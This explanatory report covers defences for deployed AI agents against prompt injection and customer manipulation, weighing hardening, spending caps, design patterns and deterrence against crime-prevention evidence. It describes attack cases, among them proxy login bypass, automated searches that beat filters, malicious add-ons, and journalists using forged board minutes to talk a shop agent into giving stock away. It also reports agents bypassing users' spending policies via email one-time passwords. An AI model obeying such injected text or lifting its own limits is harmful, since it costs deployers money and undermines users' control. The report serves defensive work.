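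Most of the panels that Censys found required a password-like token, but some owners lost that protection without knowing it. OpenClaw trusted connections from its own machine, and many people put a program called a reverse proxy in front of it to handle remote access. Every visitor's request then reached OpenClaw from its own machine, so it treated strangers as the owner and skipped the login, as ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities* explains. Anyone who found such a panel needed almost no skill to exploit this.

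The developers changed the software to let owners specify which proxies to expect, and they made the defaults stricter. OpenClaw now requires a login by default and creates a token during setup, even for local use. It won't start if an owner tries to open it to outside connections without a login. Owners get this protection without having to think about it, as Dutch drivers did with immobilisers.

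Exposure seems to have fallen after the first wave of publicity. The security site CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, compares SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 with 63,070 found through Censys on 31 March, a drop of 53%. It attributes the drop to software updates, firewall changes and owners who switched back to local connections. A fall is plausible, but its size is unknown because the two figures come from different companies and another estimate for late March was about 500,000.

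Nobody has published a count of break-ins before and after the fixes, so their effect on attackers is also unknown. Attackers evidently kept looking for targets, since on 31 March a monitoring service saw 9,993 internet addresses scanning for the network port that OpenClaw uses and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Some of the scanners may have been looking for other software that uses the same port.

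A login stops people who only know how to search for an open panel, but experts have found other ways in. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a flaw in which a malicious link made the owner's browser send its login token to the attacker, who could then run programs on the owner's machine. A login also does little against indirect injection.

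### Limiting who may instruct the agent

Anyone who knows an agent's account on a messaging app can write to it. OpenClaw's *Security* page describes how to limit whom the agent answers. On most channels, a stranger who sends a direct message gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message itself. In group chats, the agent answers only in approved groups, usually when someone mentions it by name. On a few workplace channels, the agent trusts every member by default, so a resentful colleague could still give it orders.

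These rules stop an unskilled stranger and barely inconvenience an owner who talks to few people. An expert has to get text to the agent through a trusted person, perhaps by sending a document that an approved colleague will forward. A lucky amateur can do the same, and Opus 5.5's weakness against pasted text makes that route more attractive.

A shop's support agent can't use an approved list without turning customers away. But it can require customers to log in to an account with a real order before discussing refunds, which most customers with a genuine claim could do. This doesn't stop dishonest customers who have a real order, so for them the deployer has to rely on the model's resistance to manipulation and on limits to what the agent can pay out.

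### Fewer tries and less feedback

Limiting an attacker's tries can protect an agent as much as using a better model. In the Opus 4.5 results, allowing 10 tries instead of 100 would have reduced the attacker's chance of success from 63% to 33.6%, and allowing only one would have reduced it to 4.7%. A limit of ten would also have stopped more than half of the searches that eventually beat undefended Gemini.

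Limiting an attacker's tries only works if the deployer can count them. Someone with ten accounts gets ten times as many, and an expert can practise on their own copy of the agent and send the deployer only the finished attack. If the attacker plants text on a website, the attacker gets another try each time an agent reads it, and no deployer sees them all. A limit therefore works best against a person typing to the agent from an account that is hard to replace, such as one tied to past purchases.

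The system also has to count attempts reliably. Before version 2026.3.31, attackers could use fake device tokens to get around OpenClaw's limit on login attempts and keep guessing weak passwords, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws. The entry recorded no known exploitation. Limits may also lock out legitimate users, such as a customer who rewords a request several times because their problem is complicated.

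Attackers learn from what the agent shows them. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the agent's output and, when attacking filters, the filter's confidence score. They explain that with only a success or failure signal, the search would have been random guessing. They also trained a model to attack through repeated practice. It did badly against one defence at first, then improved sharply once it had a few partial successes to refine. Participants in their contest could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which few real attackers can do.

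A deployer can withhold most of this feedback by hiding the agent's reasoning and giving the same brief refusal whatever the cause. Keeping the defence secret seems to help only a little. The search beat MELON on one model 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full information. A deployer can't hide all feedback, because a customer can always see whether the refund arrived. Honest customers also need to know why the agent refused them, or they can't correct a mistyped order number.

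Nobody has yet measured how much attacks by unskilled people fall when an agent gives less feedback. Less feedback might discourage someone who was enjoying the agent's replies, but a beginner who sends one copied message and leaves wouldn't notice the difference.

### Vetting add-ons

An add-on may run with all the agent's permissions, so it can do harm without manipulating the model. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* puts 11.7% of reported OpenClaw weaknesses in a group that includes untrusted skills, plugins and other software the agent depends on.

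Simple checks should catch many of the malicious skills found so far, because their makers reused the same tricks. A check for the fake-component trick alone would have caught 86% of the skills in one collection, though their makers would presumably have changed the trick once it stopped working. An expert could also publish a harmless skill and alter it after approval, so a library has to check updates as carefully as first versions.

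False alarms make vetting slow. CyberDesserts cites the security company Snyk's finding that 36% of available skills had a prompt injection risk. If a scanner flagged that share of the 98,380 skills in the earlier snapshot, reviewers would have to examine about 35,000 to find the 157 confirmed as malicious. A deployer can avoid most of this work by allowing only a short list of add-ons that someone has read and preventing the agent from installing others itself. Users then have to wait for new features or do without them.

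### The measures compared

Experiments support the entries below on training and filters. The other entries rest mainly on incidents and on inference from attacks that didn't test each measure separately.

| Measure | Unskilled attacker | Expert | Legitimate user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Copied text fails much more often (35% to 5% in one test) | Needs more tries (14 to 37 in the same test) | Little or no cost |
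| Input filters | Copied text fails sometimes or always, depending on the filter | Usually needs a few dozen more tries at most | Can lose nearly half of completed tasks; may pay more |
| Requiring login | Shut out, unless the password is weak | Needs a software flaw or a stolen token | Small cost for private agents; turns away some users of public ones |
| Limiting who may instruct | Strangers can't give orders directly | Must reach the agent through a trusted person or document | Has to approve new contacts |
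| Limiting tries | Fewer chances to get lucky or reword | Little cost if they can practise elsewhere | Occasional lockouts |
| Giving less feedback | Harder to learn from failure; no effect on a single copied message | Slower search | Less helpful refusals |
| Vetting add-ons | Repeated tricks stop working | Must disguise the add-on or change it later | Fewer add-ons and longer waits |

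## Making a successful attack worth less

Reward reduction limits what an attacker gains when an attack succeeds. For example, if a shop's payment system rejects any refund above $20, a customer who completely fools the refund agent still gets at most $20 per refund. Filtering out manipulative messages is hardening instead, because it makes the agent more difficult to fool.

The limit must be enforced where the attacker's messages can't change it. If the deployer only writes "never refund more than $20" in the agent's instructions, a persuasive customer may talk the model out of it, so this instruction is another form of hardening even though it sets a dollar amount.

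### Locked phones and less cash

In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone from reactivating an iPhone without the owner's password, even after wiping it. A thief can steal the phone as easily as before but will struggle to sell it as a working phone.

In June 2014, the New York State Attorney General's office published police figures on the lock's first months. In New York City, robberies involving Apple products fell 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with the same months of 2013, and thefts of Apple products from the person without force fell 29%. But robberies overall fell 10% and thefts from the person overall fell 18%, so more than half of each drop might have happened without the lock. In the six months after Apple introduced the lock, iPhone robberies fell 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London.

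Robberies and thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no comparable lock at the time, rose more than 40% in New York. Thieves may have switched brands, which would suggest they knew about the lock and cared about resale value. Samsung phones may also have become more common. The figures aren't adjusted for the number of phones in use, so it's impossible to distinguish between the two explanations from them alone.

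The evidence on cash comes from a better comparison. In the 1990s, American states switched welfare benefits from paper cheques to payment cards, which left less cash on the streets of poor neighbourhoods. Missouri's counties switched at different times, and Richard Wright, Erdal Tekin and colleagues used those differences in their 2014 working paper *Less Cash, Less Crime* to estimate that the cards reduced overall crime by 9.8%. Burglary, assault and larceny fell, but rape, which has little to do with cash, did not.

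A national fall in crime can't easily explain a drop that followed each county's own date. But welfare rules were also changing in other ways during those years, and it is harder to credit missing cash for a drop in assault than for a drop in burglary. Many offenders could also learn about the changes quickly in both cases, because they affected every new iPhone owner who used the lock or every welfare recipient in a county, whereas a single deployer's refund limit is much less visible.

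### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. For example, a support agent may need to look up one customer's order, but the same login might let it export everyone's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests blocking access to other customers' data for the whole conversation.

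*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for rating the risks of a particular deployment and applies it to a developer who uses OpenClaw to help run a booking service. One risk, which required no attacker, was that the agent might write a faulty database command and overwrite many customers' bookings. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowered that risk's rating from high to moderate.

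Their main example was a malicious customer with little technical skill who tries to get other customers' records by emailing the support address with instructions hidden in an attachment. They rated this risk very high, at 9. Running the agent's commands in a sealed container without network access did not lower the rating, because the email tool ran outside the container and the developer's chat app could leak data by automatically loading a link in the agent's reply.

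Two further limits lowered the rating to 3, or moderate: the agent could email only approved recipients, and software removed suspicious links from its replies. Throughout, Van hamme and colleagues assumed that the hidden instructions were still very likely to work, because the agent's job was to read customers' emails. These ratings are expert judgements on coarse scales rather than measurements of actual break-ins, but they do show how easily a deployer can block one outgoing route and overlook two others.

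Agents also rarely need to see the passwords they use. Separate software can hold a password and use it when the agent requests a permitted action. Someone who hijacks the agent can still misuse the permitted actions while they control it, but can't copy the password and use it later.

All these limits make agents less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting each permission for one task and withdrawing it afterwards, but this works badly for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. An agent that can only write to approved recipients cannot answer a new customer until someone adds the address.

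### Limiting what an agent can spend or promise

A deployer can cap each payment, each customer's total and the agent's total for the day. If only individual refunds are capped, at $20 for example, a customer can still ask for 50 of them, so a limit per customer is also needed. Someone with 50 accounts can get around that limit, but the agent's daily cap still restricts how much they can take.

Delays help when someone uses the time to check for fraud. A shop could hold refunds for a day and send them only to the card that paid for the order, so that a fraudster can't direct the money elsewhere. The idea comes from banks, whose ability to reverse fraudulent transfers makes stolen accounts much less valuable to thieves. Honest customers will wait longer, and someone whose old card has expired will need help from a person. Nobody can reverse a data leak the way a bank reverses a transfer.

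The agent must not be able to lift its own limits. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models that could read one-time passwords sent to the user's email. Nine bypassed the user's own policies to raise spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A confirmation code can't prove that a person approved an action if the agent can open the mailbox.

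Contracts, large payments and other binding promises can go to a person for approval, but that person has to pay attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions, and the Frontier Model Forum raises the same concern about people who click through requests without reading them. A shop manager who has to approve every $3 refund will probably make worse decisions about $3,000 refunds.

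### Design patterns that take choices away from the agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it reads can't trigger a consequential action, even if the text fools the model. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each design gives up some generality.

| Pattern | How it works | What it denies the attacker | What usefulness it costs |
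|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Any action not on the list | The agent can't handle requests nobody foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its steps before reading outside text | Adding or swapping steps | The agent can't change course because of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Using one document to affect how the agent treats the others | Some jobs don't break down into such simple answers |
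| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text; a second reads it but has no tools | Giving orders to the model that has the tools | The first model can't act on details it isn't allowed to see |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Rewriting the program | The model has to foresee what the job will involve |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Using the request's wording to shape the answer | The answer may miss details in the request |

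Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a second recipient or make the assistant delete files, but it can change the contents of that email. The damage could be greater if the user is replying to the attacker, since hidden text in the attacker's email might make the assistant include private information in the reply.

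Map-reduce limits what an attacker can do with a malicious file. If the job is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At most, the attacker can get the file wrongly counted as an invoice, which they could also have done by sending a fake one.

How much a design pattern reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little by fixing its plan in advance, because the right steps rarely depend on what a stranger's message contains. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if it can't see the results, it can't tell whether they answer the question or whether to try a different search.

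A fixed list of permitted actions also protects less if the person who wrote it didn't anticipate how those actions could be combined. For example, searching for files and moving files each look harmless, but together they could let an attacker find private documents and put them on a public network drive.

The agent-building method CaMeL combines several of these ideas. It turns the user's request into a program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that ordinary software can block data from being sent where it shouldn't go. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL's guarantees as deterministic, because they don't depend on a model recognising an attack.

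### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A deployer could restrict it to known senders, but it would then ignore new customers. The deployer could instead remove its access to old messages, but then it couldn't look up what the user promised last month. Or the deployer could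 have it write drafts for the user to send. That is probably the smallest sacrifice for someone at a desk, though it defeats the purpose for someone who wants the inbox handled overnight.

The rule resembles what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The trifecta is about data theft, but Meta's third property also includes making changes, so the rule covers a hijacked agent that deletes files without sending any data out.

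An agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous, although the rule's diagram, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair "Safe". A refund agent with no access to private data would satisfy the rule, but a customer could still talk it into paying out, so it would also need a spending cap. The rule also covers only one session at a time, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent's memory can store malicious text and bring it back later. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday and open private files on Tuesday without breaking the rule on either day.

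### Project Vend

The most detailed public record of ordinary people talking an agent out of money comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, which consisted of a fridge and some baskets of snacks. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

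Anthropic staff, whom the company describes as not entirely typical customers, persuaded the agent to issue numerous discount codes without using technical tricks. Many other people then used those codes to lower prices the agent had already quoted. The agent also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

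The shop also lost money when no one was manipulating the agent. Its steepest loss came when the agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost without researching what they were worth. The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so its training apparently helped it recognise dangerous requests but not ones that would lose money.

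Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the partners gave the shop newer models and different rules. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before ordering, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had no direct access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. A second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, became its manager and had to approve its financial decisions.

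After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Cash rejected more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of almost 90%. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring permission from a second copy of the model was a poor substitute for a limit built into the payment system.

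Loss-making weeks nevertheless became rare. Anthropic credits the required procedures more than the manager, whose presence may even have hurt. Several other changes came around the same time, and staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so no one can tell from the record how much any one rule contributed.

The agents also nearly made an illegal contract. An engineer proposed setting a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds of onions for $260. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Requiring a person to review every contract would have been more dependable than relying on an employee who happened to know the law.

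### The newsroom test

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the shop. The agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 on its own, according to Futurism. According to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, the first version followed its rules while only a few people were talking to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

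One reporter took more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused the agent of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

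A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either the limit didn't apply to that order or a person let it through. Even a perfectly enforced limit wouldn't have prevented much of the giveaway, because it covered the agent's purchases and not the prices it charged. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stopped the agent from giving the snacks away, even if it still acted as though it had a Soviet past.

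The second version used a newer model, added Cash as manager, and refused price cuts for a while. The first reporter then returned with a forged company document and fake board minutes that suspended Cash's authority. Cash discussed this with the shopkeeper and accepted the decision, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent might have lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to customers.

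These journalists needed no expertise in AI, but they weren't purely opportunistic. They had time, an invitation and an audience, and 140 messages is a lot of effort for a reward of free crisps. Their success is good evidence that attackers' lack of technical skill gives a deployer little protection, but weaker evidence that a passing customer would make the same effort.

Later agents seem harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) described a test in which about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to break a newer Andon Labs agent. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues, and the agent rejected it. The test involved fewer people and a different job, so it can't be compared directly with the newspaper's. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, who has an obvious interest in saying so, also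 said that six months into the Anthropic project the vending machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring.

Profits are a poor measure of resistance to attack, because a shop can lose money without anyone cheating it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the Andon Labs café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs as much as the café takes in, or more.

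### Limits that apply to experts too

The filters and training in the previous section worked much better against copied attacks than against automated searches for better wording. A $20 cap in a payment system holds against both, because the payment system doesn't take the conversation as input. Even an expert who takes complete control of the agent can get no more than $20, the same as an amateur.

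Reducing the reward is especially useful to a deployer who doesn't know who is attacking, because it limits losses whatever the attack success rate. Estimates of that rate can be badly wrong, or go out of date when someone publishes a better attack. A daily limit of $500 on refunds keeps refund losses to at most $500 a day even if every attack works. The *Wall Street Journal* lost only about $1,000 to nearly 70 determined people, largely because its agent had a small balance and a fridge of snacks to give away. The same agent would have lost far more running a jewellery shop.

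Experts are still better at finding an exit that the deployer forgot, as in the booking service, or a harmful combination of permitted actions. They can also attack the software that enforces the limit, but that requires a flaw in ordinary code, which programmers can test and repair more reliably than a model's judgement. Some agents also need powers that no cap can make safe. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, must be able to change them.

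### Unseen limits, vandals and small prizes

A limit deters only people who know about it, and many car thieves seem to have missed or ignored the stickers on upgraded Hyundais. A customer seeking a refund can read a notice that the assistant can't pay out more than $20, and the notice will be believable if it is true. Someone who plants instructions on a web page doesn't know which agents will read it or what each can do. One deployer's limits will hardly affect that person's decision, but a limit built into most agents by default might, just as Activation Lock could deter thieves after they came to expect it.

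A limit that attackers don't know about still reduces the deployer's losses, though attempts may continue at the same rate, wasting staff time and cluttering the logs. Deterrence is an added benefit, and nobody has measured how large it is for agents.

People who attack for fun are harder to discourage, because the shop can't limit how much they enjoy it. The journalists probably valued the story of how they got a PlayStation more than the PlayStation itself. A refund cap also doesn't prevent what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call "screenshot attacks", in which someone shares an embarrassing reply from a company's chatbot. An agent that can only choose among approved replies would give attackers nothing embarrassing to share, but it would be much less helpful to everyone else.

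Against vandals, who want to destroy something rather than profit, the deployer has to limit the damage. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, and a recent backup that the agent can't reach lets the deployer restore lost data quickly. Attackers may also get bored. Anthropic's staff eventually slowed down, and the company brought in the journalists partly because the novelty of tricking the agent seemed to be wearing off. But that took months, and the shop was giving away stock in the meantime.

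Capping how much each agent can spend is less effective when one attack reaches many agents. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and 0.2% comply, a $20 cap on each still gives the attacker $400. An expert whose text worked on half of them could collect $100,000. Each deployer would lose only $20, so none would have much reason to investigate. The companies that process the payments or supply the agents are better placed to respond, because they can see thousands of agents paying the same account and freeze it.

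Within a single business, a cap on the agent's daily total limits how much small payouts can add up to. But a vandal can exploit the cap by using up the day's $500 in the first hour, which stops the agent from paying honest customers until the next day unless a person steps in to approve their claims.

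## Raising the risk of being caught and removing temptation

A customer who fails to talk a refund agent into paying has usually lost only a few minutes. A deployer can make such attempts riskier by making it likely that someone will notice and act. Criminologists use "deterrence" only for cases where people hold back because they fear the consequences, although the word is often used for anything that puts attackers off. A login page keeps strangers out whether or not they fear the consequences, but the threat of losing an account works only on someone who expects the deployer to carry it out. Banning a customer after an attack also blocks further attempts from that account, even if the customer never feared a ban.

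### Certainty and severity

In the formula for an attacker's profit, the expected penalty is *qL*, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $200 and a 10% chance of losing $20 both cost $2 on average, but real offenders apparently don't treat them alike. *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the consequences.

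Penalties for most crimes rise sharply when an offender reaches adulthood, but a study of Florida records found no clear drop in offending at 18. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. Under California's "three strikes" law, people facing a very long sentence for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but Nagin doubts that this justified the cost of the extra imprisonment. The evidence that police presence deters crime is more consistent. In one randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols in high-crime places cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

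Nagin suggests that people who are arrested can lose their job or their family's respect whatever the court decides, which would explain why the length of the sentence matters less than the risk of being caught. But a deployer who detects every attempt and never responds won't deter attackers, because being caught then has no consequences.

Most of this evidence concerns police on the street. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and tricking a refund agent is closer to fraud. Nagin thinks police deter mainly by being visible before a crime, rather than by investigating it afterwards. If the same is true of agents, logs that nobody opens until the end of the month will deter few people. The psychologist Tom Tyler adds in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) that researchers regard deterrence as an expensive way to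 get small improvements in behaviour.

### Warnings on hacked computers

Researchers have tested warnings on real intruders by using honeypots, which are computers set up to be broken into. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set some honeypots to show a warning once an intruder got in and others to show nothing. Their first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and their second recorded 3,768 on 502. The warning shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave at once or come less often. During repeat visits, the effect was weaker on computers with fast connections, which are presumably more useful to an intruder.

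Replications have produced mixed results. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned honeypots to show a surveillance message. During longer first visits, intruders who saw the message were less likely to type any commands, which the paper called "modest support" for deterrence. In a 2017 experiment summarised in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, a warning had no significant effect on whether intruders moved around the system or changed file permissions.

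The wording of a warning may matter, but *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that it does. The study used data from 295 honeypots at a Chinese university, where intruders saw a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. The researchers expected threatened intruders to check sooner whether anyone was watching, but 56% to 62% of each group began with a command that gathers information about the computer. Only one of 36 statistical comparisons was significant, about what chance alone would produce. Some intruders may not have understood the messages.

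Hattie Jones analyzed the same data earlier and found that the moral appeal reduced intruders' activity, while both threats increased it. Of the 478 break-ins in which someone typed a command, only 81 were in the moral-appeal group, compared with 130 to 135 in each of the other groups. That fits her result if the groups started out equal in size.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime-prevention programmes, rates warning banners "Ineffective", although it found that they slightly shortened intruders' visits across several studies. A shorter visit does little to protect a deployer whose agent can issue a refund in seconds. The intruders had also already broken in when they saw the banner. A notice that customers read before they start typing might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

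### Police action against attacks for hire

Booters are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription costs about $10 to $20 a month and takes almost no skill to use, so booter customers are a reasonable match for low-skill opportunists.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied how police action affected the number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019. They counted attacks with a network of decoy machines and checked the pattern against booters' self-reported totals. They used a regression to estimate the number of attacks expected each week, given the long-term trend and the season. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used similar methods and more data sources to study two later rounds of seizures. The table combines the results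 of both papers.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack network, alongside other police actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
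| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses (December 2022) | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more (May 2023) | No clear effect | None |

The figures up to 2018 may overstate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number, then matched them to events from a list of about a dozen police actions and court cases, so some matches could be coincidences. The 2022 seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often fall anyway, and Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

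More than half of the booters seized in December 2022 returned, in a median of one day, and all of those seized in May 2023 returned, in a median of two days. The reopened sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, yet the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, probably because customers found other services. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), which covers the 2018 seizures, notes that seizing a booter's website leaves the machines behind its attacks available to others.

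A seizure also takes away the customer's means of attack, so even a large fall in attacks may have little to do with fear. A British advertising campaign is a cleaner test because it removed no booters. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts telling young people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. The slope of the trend in attacks on British targets fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in Britain resumed after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Britain and America may also have differed in other ways during those months.

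The adverts may have worked partly by informing people. Many booter customers wrongly thought the services were legal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the 2025 research, notes that very few visitors to the seized sites tried to hide their internet addresses. People that careless may well reconsider after learning that the police are interested. By 2023, forum users were less likely to describe booters as legal and more likely to mention a risk of arrest, although few discussed it.

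Police have since tried to contact customers on a much larger scale. In April 2026, authorities in 21 countries warned more than 75,000 people and arrested four, according to ThaiCERT's *Operation PowerOFF Identifies Over 75,000 DDoS Users, Shuts Down 53 Illegal Domains* (2026). Police had data on more than three million accounts, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). That is roughly one warning for every 40 accounts, so any one customer is still unlikely to be contacted.

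### Which attackers a deployer can identify

No published experiment has measured whether people who attack AI agents respond to the risk of being caught, so the advice below is inferred from evidence on crime and from how each route of attack works.

| Route | What may identify the attacker | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to the agent | A customer's or employee's login | Reverse the refund, close the account or discipline the employee |
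| Text hidden in a web page | Often only the page's address | Report the page to its host |
| Text hidden in an email | A sender's address, which may be false or stolen | Block the sender |
| Control panel left open | An internet address, possibly someone else's | Block it and change the passwords |
| Malicious add-on | The publisher's account | Ask the library to remove the add-on and close the account |

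The risk of being caught should deter logged-in customers most. Someone who has bought from a shop for years could lose an account they value, and the shop has their address. An employee who manipulates an internal agent risks their job. But deployers usually can't find out who wrote an instruction hidden in a web page. The website's owner may be innocent if someone else posted the text in a comment.

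Attackers who want money are a partial exception because, unlike pranksters, they need a way to receive it, which can leave a trail. The payment link in the $5,000 PayPal instructions, for example, could give investigators a lead.

A deployer also has to avoid punishing the victim. If a customer's shopping agent reads a malicious page and then tries to make fraudulent purchases, the attempts will appear in the shop's logs under the customer's account. The logs need to record both whose session it was and which document the agent read before it acted.

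Identity checks make it easier to impose consequences, but they also take up honest people's time and reduce their privacy. A shop that collects passport scans to prevent $20 refund fraud ends up storing data that is much more valuable to a thief than the refund. For small refunds, a past order and the original payment card should be enough. Stronger checks make more sense for an agent that can change a customer's bank details. Some people don't have the required documents, and others have good reasons not to give their names, for example when they ask a health service's agent about a sensitive problem.

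Full conversation logs create similar problems, because customers mention illnesses, addresses and family disputes. A deployer can keep records of tool calls and payments longer than the conversations, and limit who can read either. Deleting conversations sooner makes some investigations harder, since a payment record may not show how the attacker persuaded the agent.

Automatic bans can also affect many more honest customers than attackers. Suppose one customer in 1,000 tries to cheat, and a fraud detector catches 95% of cheats but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 customers, it would flag 95 cheats and 999 honest people. Sending flagged claims to staff for review would still give cheats a reason to worry, and would do much less harm to honest customers than closing all 1,094 accounts.

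### Notices and decoy credentials

A notice can tell customers that staff review refund claims and close accounts for fraud. The booter adverts suggest that such information can influence people who didn't realise they were breaking rules, but the honeypot results are a reason not to rely on threats. The notice should be true, because customers who cheat and hear nothing will soon learn that nobody is checking, and may tell others.

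Decoy credentials are fake passwords or keys that a deployer plants where an intruder might find them. Maimon explains in *Existing Evidence for the Effectiveness of Honeypots in Preventing Cyber Crime Incidents* that honeypots are good at detecting intrusions because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so any activity suggests a break-in. A decoy key among an agent's files works the same way. If someone tries to use it, the deployer learns that the agent's files have leaked, and may get an internet address to investigate.

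Decoys collect little information about ordinary customers, which makes them better for privacy than recording every conversation. But an honest agent searching widely for a setting may open one by accident. Decoys also won't catch a customer who persuades an agent to issue a refund without opening any files.

### Decoys that stop AI intruders

Some attackers now use AI agents to explore and take over computer systems. Tracebit, which sells decoys, has tested decoys meant to interrupt these agents as well as detect them. In Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), five AI models attacked a simulated company's cloud account. Some runs included a decoy password containing text that set off the attacking model's safety restrictions.

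| Result, averaged across five models | No decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent completed at least one of ten possible attacks | 91% | 15% |

The tests consisted of 152 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Every agent that completed an attack despite the decoy also set off the decoy's alarm, so the defender would at least have known about the attack.

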